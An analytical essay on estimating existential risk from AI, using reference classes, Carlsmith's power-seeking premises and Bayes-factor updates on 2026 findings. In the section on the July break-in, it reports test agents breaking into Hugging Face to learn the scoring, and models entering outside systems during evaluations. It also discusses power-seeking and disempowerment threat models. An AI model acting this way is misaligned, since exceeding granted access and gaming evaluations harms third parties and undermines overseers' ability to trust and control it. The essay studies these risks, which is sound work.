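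Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that Ord's total is about 16 times the superforecasters' and discusses whether people should lower their own estimates. Some of the gap arises because Ord's total also includes catastrophes that leave many survivors and covers the period to 2120. A reader has to adjust for these differences before updating on the two figures.

### Checks on a list

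Knowing about these errors helps, but it isn't enough to prevent them. The CIA chapter reports that people who have learned about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number they see, still do it. Practical training may work better. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) found that less than an hour of training in avoiding such errors made geopolitical forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group. Those forecasts were about fairly near events, so the training might help less with estimating existential risk over a century.

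The simplest check is to write down a total before listing any causes, as the reader who estimated 3% did. After she has listed them and reached 15%, she can wait a few weeks and estimate a shorter list without looking at her old numbers. Suppose she combines AI and engineered pandemics into "new technologies" and gives the category 9%, when her separate estimates had added up to 13%. If she has learned nothing in the meantime, the 4-point difference probably comes from how she divided the causes. She shouldn't be confident in either number, and she can't tell from the difference which one is right.

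She should also list the ways humanity could avoid disaster, such as treaties, better vaccines, or a dangerous technology proving harder to build than expected. In the support theory example, if this raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 19 to 30, the judged probability of catastrophe would fall from 10.4% to 6.8%.

Estimating frequencies may reduce the effect of unpacking. A forecaster can imagine 1,000 centuries that look to her like this one, then ask how many end in catastrophe and how many of those catastrophes each cause accounts for. She should also express every probability both as a percentage and as odds. If 0.1% seems low to her but 1 in 1,000 seems high, she hasn't settled on an estimate yet.

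To test whether her remainder is large enough to cover the causes she missed, she can ask someone else to suggest some. If she reserved only 0.5% for everything not on her list, and a friend names a cause that she would put at 1%, her remainder was too small. She can also keep a record of the dangers she considered and dismissed, with her first estimate for each. After a few years, the record will show roughly how often her first impressions hold up, and she can use that to decide how far to move the next alarming estimate toward the average.

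## A revision worked through for AI

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, so revising the AI estimate changes the total more than revising any other. We can revise it for the period up to 2070, the date both Zachary Freitas-Groff and Joe Carlsmith used. Freitas-Groff supplies a prior from past cases, and Carlsmith breaks the risk into steps that new evidence can support or undermine.

### Reference classes for the prior

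In 2023 Freitas-Groff collected past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and counted how often they ended in extinction. His prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined these events. The table shows four of his reference classes, with two kinds of average for each.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean, 50 years | Geometric mean, 50 years |
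|---|---|---|
| Species wiped out after a much more capable species arrives | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All his classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

Someone who classes AI as a new intelligent species starts with a risk estimate more than a thousand times higher than someone who classes it as one more alleged extinction threat.

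Even within one class, the result depends on what counts as a member. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only relevant case, the extinction rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is 6.25%. The average across the roughly 450 primate species is 0.11%.

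Inventions raise the same problem. No invention has caused human extinction yet, so he used Jeffreys's prior, which gives about 6% after seven harmless cases and 0.6% after 81. Those figures are roughly the ends of his range for this class. A forecaster's estimate depends on how finely she divides the history of technology.

The choice of averaging rule changes the result more than a hundredfold, because a geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean seems better here, because asteroids and invading species can hardly both be good models of AI.

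These figures cover only extinction. Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of humanity's resources AI would come to control, and got means of about 16% to 26%. He expects existential risk to lie between the two sets of numbers, because it includes permanent loss of control but not every future in which AI runs much of the economy.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the danger from an argument with six premises. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability of the whole chain:

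$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx5.1\%$$

| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability in 2021 | Product after evidence with a Bayes factor of 3 | Product if the premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
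| Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: losing power in this way destroys humanity's potential | 95% | 5.3% | 5.4% |

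The third column shows the effect of evidence that changes the probability of one premise and leaves the others unchanged. The product rises in the same proportion as that probability. A factor of 3 in favour of alignment difficulty raises that premise from 40% to 67%, and the product from 5.1% to 8.6%. The same factor on feasibility raises the product only to 6.7%, because feasibility was already likely. Even proof that such systems are feasible would leave the product below 8%.

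In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%. That rise requires an overall Bayes factor of at least 2.1. Only a change to the premise on alignment difficulty or the one on disempowerment could have produced it alone, but smaller changes to several premises could have produced it together. Both estimates are now useful mainly as a record of what a careful person believed before the evidence of the past few years.

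Carlsmith left out other ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as helping a dictator take permanent control, so the product of his probabilities is not a complete estimate of the risk from AI. He also warned that his premises are imprecise and his numbers highly unstable.

If a reader starts from the reference classes, how much Carlsmith's argument should move her again depends on the average she chose. Going from 3.75% to 5% takes a Bayes factor of only about 1.4, while going from 0.03% to 5% takes one of about 160. She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Carlsmith discusses the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as background to his argument, and she has already used it if she took her prior from the fate of other species. But his objection to the comparison may be new to her, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people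 can control many aspects of how they build AI.

### Evidence from 2026

Four findings from 2026 bear on different premises. The Bayes factors for these findings are judgements, and a reasonable person could choose others. Each factor is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

#### Growth in capability

The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cites the earlier finding that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so doubling every seven months would have taken it to roughly 7 hours by November 2026. Public models now reach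 up to 27 hours, but the comparison is rough because METR's newer tasks are harder.

How surprising this was depends on when a forecaster last updated. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance that the figure would fall between about 15 and 40. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, so her forecast looked too low. But the November figure is close to her median. It would have greatly surprised someone relying on the old trend, but it gives anyone who shared her forecast little reason to change their mind.

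The evidence bears mainly on feasibility. If powerful planning systems will be feasible by 2070, the chance of growth this fast by 2026 might have been 50%. If they won't be, it might have been 10%, since progress would have to stall later. The odds of feasibility therefore go up by a factor of 5, though anything from 2 to 10 seems defensible. This raises Carlsmith's 65% to 90%. A reader who already put feasibility at 95% would go to 99%, which hardly affects the product.

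Many forecasters were already near that point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives this century, the median expert estimate was 2050 and the median superforecaster estimate was 2047.

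Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence next year. It matters much less for feasibility by 2070, because AI would still have more than four decades to improve.

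#### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered 1.3 and 3 times as fast both plausible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR credits about 80% of the speed-up to AI. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

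In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits this finding into parts before updating on it. He became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Continued acceleration would require a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the link from better AI to labour is much stronger than he had believed, but he changed his view of the link from labour to effort only a little, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

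He also points out that someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should update more on the last link. Progress did speed up, and if extra labour from AI wasn't the cause, then each unit of effort must have achieved more than people expected. A reader who gave full credit to both explanations would count the same speed-up twice.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger TheZvi made only minor updates because he had already made the major ones. He is much more pessimistic about the danger than most people, but he is right that a person who expected the result shouldn't update much.

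In Carlsmith's argument, faster research could raise the probability of disempowerment by giving people less time to correct small failures before large ones. The connection is loose, and Carlsmith put less emphasis than other writers on AI improving itself. If we think the speed-up had a 50% chance of happening in worlds where failures grow out of control and a 40% chance in worlds where people contain them, the factor is 1.25. A range of 1 to 2 seems reasonable. Using the speed-up to update feasibility as well would overlap with the evidence from the growth in time horizons.

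#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It claims, among other things, that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

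Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

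The verdict alone does not justify lowering an estimate for 2070, because it concerns the models of July 2026 and depends on a limitation that is disappearing quickly. The risk from later systems depends on whether alignment methods work. If alignment is as hard as Carlsmith's premise requires, there is perhaps an 80% chance that reviewers would find the evidence for those methods inadequate. But careful reviewers might well say the same if alignment were fairly easy, since it is difficult to prove that the methods work in either case. Putting that chance at 67% gives a factor of 1.2 for alignment difficulty, with a range from 1 to 1.5.

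#### The July break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test.

The agents gained access nobody had given them because it helped with their task, which looks like a small example of the power-seeking that Carlsmith described. If some later systems will seek power on a trillion-dollar scale, we would expect minor incidents first, with perhaps a 60% chance of seeing one by now. If no later systems will, overeager agents in a hacking test might still have done this, say with a 30% chance. Dividing 60% by 30% gives a factor of 2 for power-seeking, with a range of 1.2 to 3.

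A reader might want to add the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which the company's models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The same partner built all four evaluations, so the incidents are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The incidents therefore support the upper half of the range for power-seeking more than they justify a separate factor.

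The break-in could also make people safer by alerting them. Carlsmith has a section on such "warning shots", so his 40% for disempowerment already allows for some response to them. A stronger response than he expected would justify a factor below 1. We can use 0.8, with a range from 0.7 to 1.

The table collects these judgements. The "cautious" column takes the least worrying end of each range and the "alarmed" column the most worrying.

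| Finding | Premise | Cautious | Middle | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capability | Feasibility | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| METR's review | Alignment difficulty | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| July break-in | Power-seeking | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Faster research | Disempowerment | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Response to the break-in | Disempowerment | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

With the middle factors, Carlsmith's estimate rises from 5.1% to 9.6%, so the five factors together have the same effect as a single Bayes factor of about 2 on the odds of catastrophe. Multiplying the five factors gives 12, and applying that to the odds of catastrophe would produce 39%. This would be wrong because each factor measures support for only one premise, and a catastrophe requires all the premises to be true.

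None of these findings directly concerns incentives. Companies' eagerness to build AI agents suggests that 80% is too low, but even raising it to 100% would increase the product by only a quarter.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

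| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The survey closed before the July break-in and METR's autumn publications, so a reader who starts from these figures can still update on them. She should apply evidence of faster progress to the probability of the rapid scenario and leave the 10% alone, because the 10% already assumes rapid progress. If she gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and the slow one 60%, her estimate for 2100 is 5.2%. If METR's findings persuade her to raise 40% to 70%, it becomes 7.6%. (This ignores anything in between, and the scenarios describe 2030, which is close enough that Naam's objection matters.)

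The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. In the rapid scenario, the estimates were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. In the slow scenario, an estimate of 2% for AI and a share of 30% imply a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. Medians need not be consistent with each other, but the typical expert seems to think that faster AI progress increases the risk from AI without changing other risks much. Some respondents disagreed, arguing that AI is becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

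The panel also forecast whether AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%. A superforecaster who gives such an event a 70% chance, and thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, shouldn't change her mind much if the event happens. It could multiply her odds of catastrophe by at most about 1.4, because even if a catastrophe were sure to be preceded by such an event, 100% is only about 1.4 times 70%. She might learn more from the details of the event.

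### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 2023 study that produced the sceptics' 0.12%, which Robins used. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they converged so little, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

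They also agreed about feasibility. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Expectations about progress in AI capabilities therefore did little to explain the disagreement, and METR's growth figures alone shouldn't bring the two groups much closer. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. In Carlsmith's terms, most of the dispute concerns alignment difficulty, power-seeking and disempowerment.

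The groups also differed on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But the groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. Some of the gap therefore reflects the choice of 2100 as the end date.

The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could replicate on its own and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of danger would move them more than theory would. The July break-in should therefore move them somewhat, although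 it falls short of the replication and shutdown test.

The more basic disagreement was again over which reference class to start from. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species, especially humans. Moving from 0.12% to 20% requires a Bayes factor of about 208, far more than the evidence of 2026 supplies.

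Readers of the study discussed why the concerned group relied on arguments with many steps. One commenter suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed that this was probably right, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with a good forecasting record is probably not good enough. The failure to persuade the superforecasters is evidence against the argument, but their record comes mostly from short-range questions. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also already lowers the result, so discounting the argument further for having many steps may count the same doubt twice.

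### Three cases carried through to the total

The low case starts from the sceptics' 0.12%, the middle case from Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, and the high case from 17% (about 1 in 6), the top of Freitas-Groff's range. The individual premises in the low and high cases are invented so that they multiply to those figures.

| Premise | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 60% | 65% | 85% |
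| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Power-seeking | 35% | 65% | 75% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 0.12% | 5.1% | 17.0% |

We can use Ord's table for the causes other than AI. His estimates for these combine to about 8.7% over a century if the risks are independent, or about 4% for the years to 2070 if the risk is spread evenly over the century. The next table applies each reading of the evidence to each starting point. Each cell gives the risk from AI, with total risk in brackets.

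| Reading of the evidence | Low start | Middle start | High start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 evidence | 0.12% (4.1%) | 5.1% (8.9%) | 17.0% (20.3%) |
| Cautious | 0.12% (4.1%) | 5.3% (9.1%) | 16.1% (19.4%) |
| Middle | 0.30% (4.3%) | 9.6% (13.2%) | 23.6% (26.7%) |
| Alarmed | 0.88% (4.8%) | 17.5% (20.8%) | 35.1% (37.7%) |

The total depends more on the starting point than on the reading of the evidence. With the middle reading, changing the starting point moves the total from 4.3% to 26.7%, or about 22 points. With the middle starting point, changing the reading moves it from 9.1% to 20.8%, or about 12 points. For someone who starts low, even the alarmed reading, which multiplies her estimate for AI by more than 7, adds less than 1 point to the total.

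These totals assume that the findings apply only to AI. If the break-in showed that institutions handle new technologies badly in general, the 4% for other causes should rise too. Doubling it to 8% would raise the middle case from 13.2% to 16.8%, a smaller change than switching to either of the other starting points.

A reader who can't choose between the starting points has to average them, and the averaging rule matters as much as it did for the reference classes. With the middle reading of the evidence, the ordinary average of the three AI estimates is 11.2%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 4.4%.

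Of the judgements about evidence, the Bayes factor for capability growth rests most on measurement but affects the estimate least. In the middle case, doubling it from 5 to 10 raises the risk from AI only from 9.6% to 10.1%, while doubling the combined factor for disempowerment from 1 to 2 raises the risk to 13.7%. Researchers can at least estimate time horizons, although Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Nobody has even roughly measured whether people would regain control after a serious failure.
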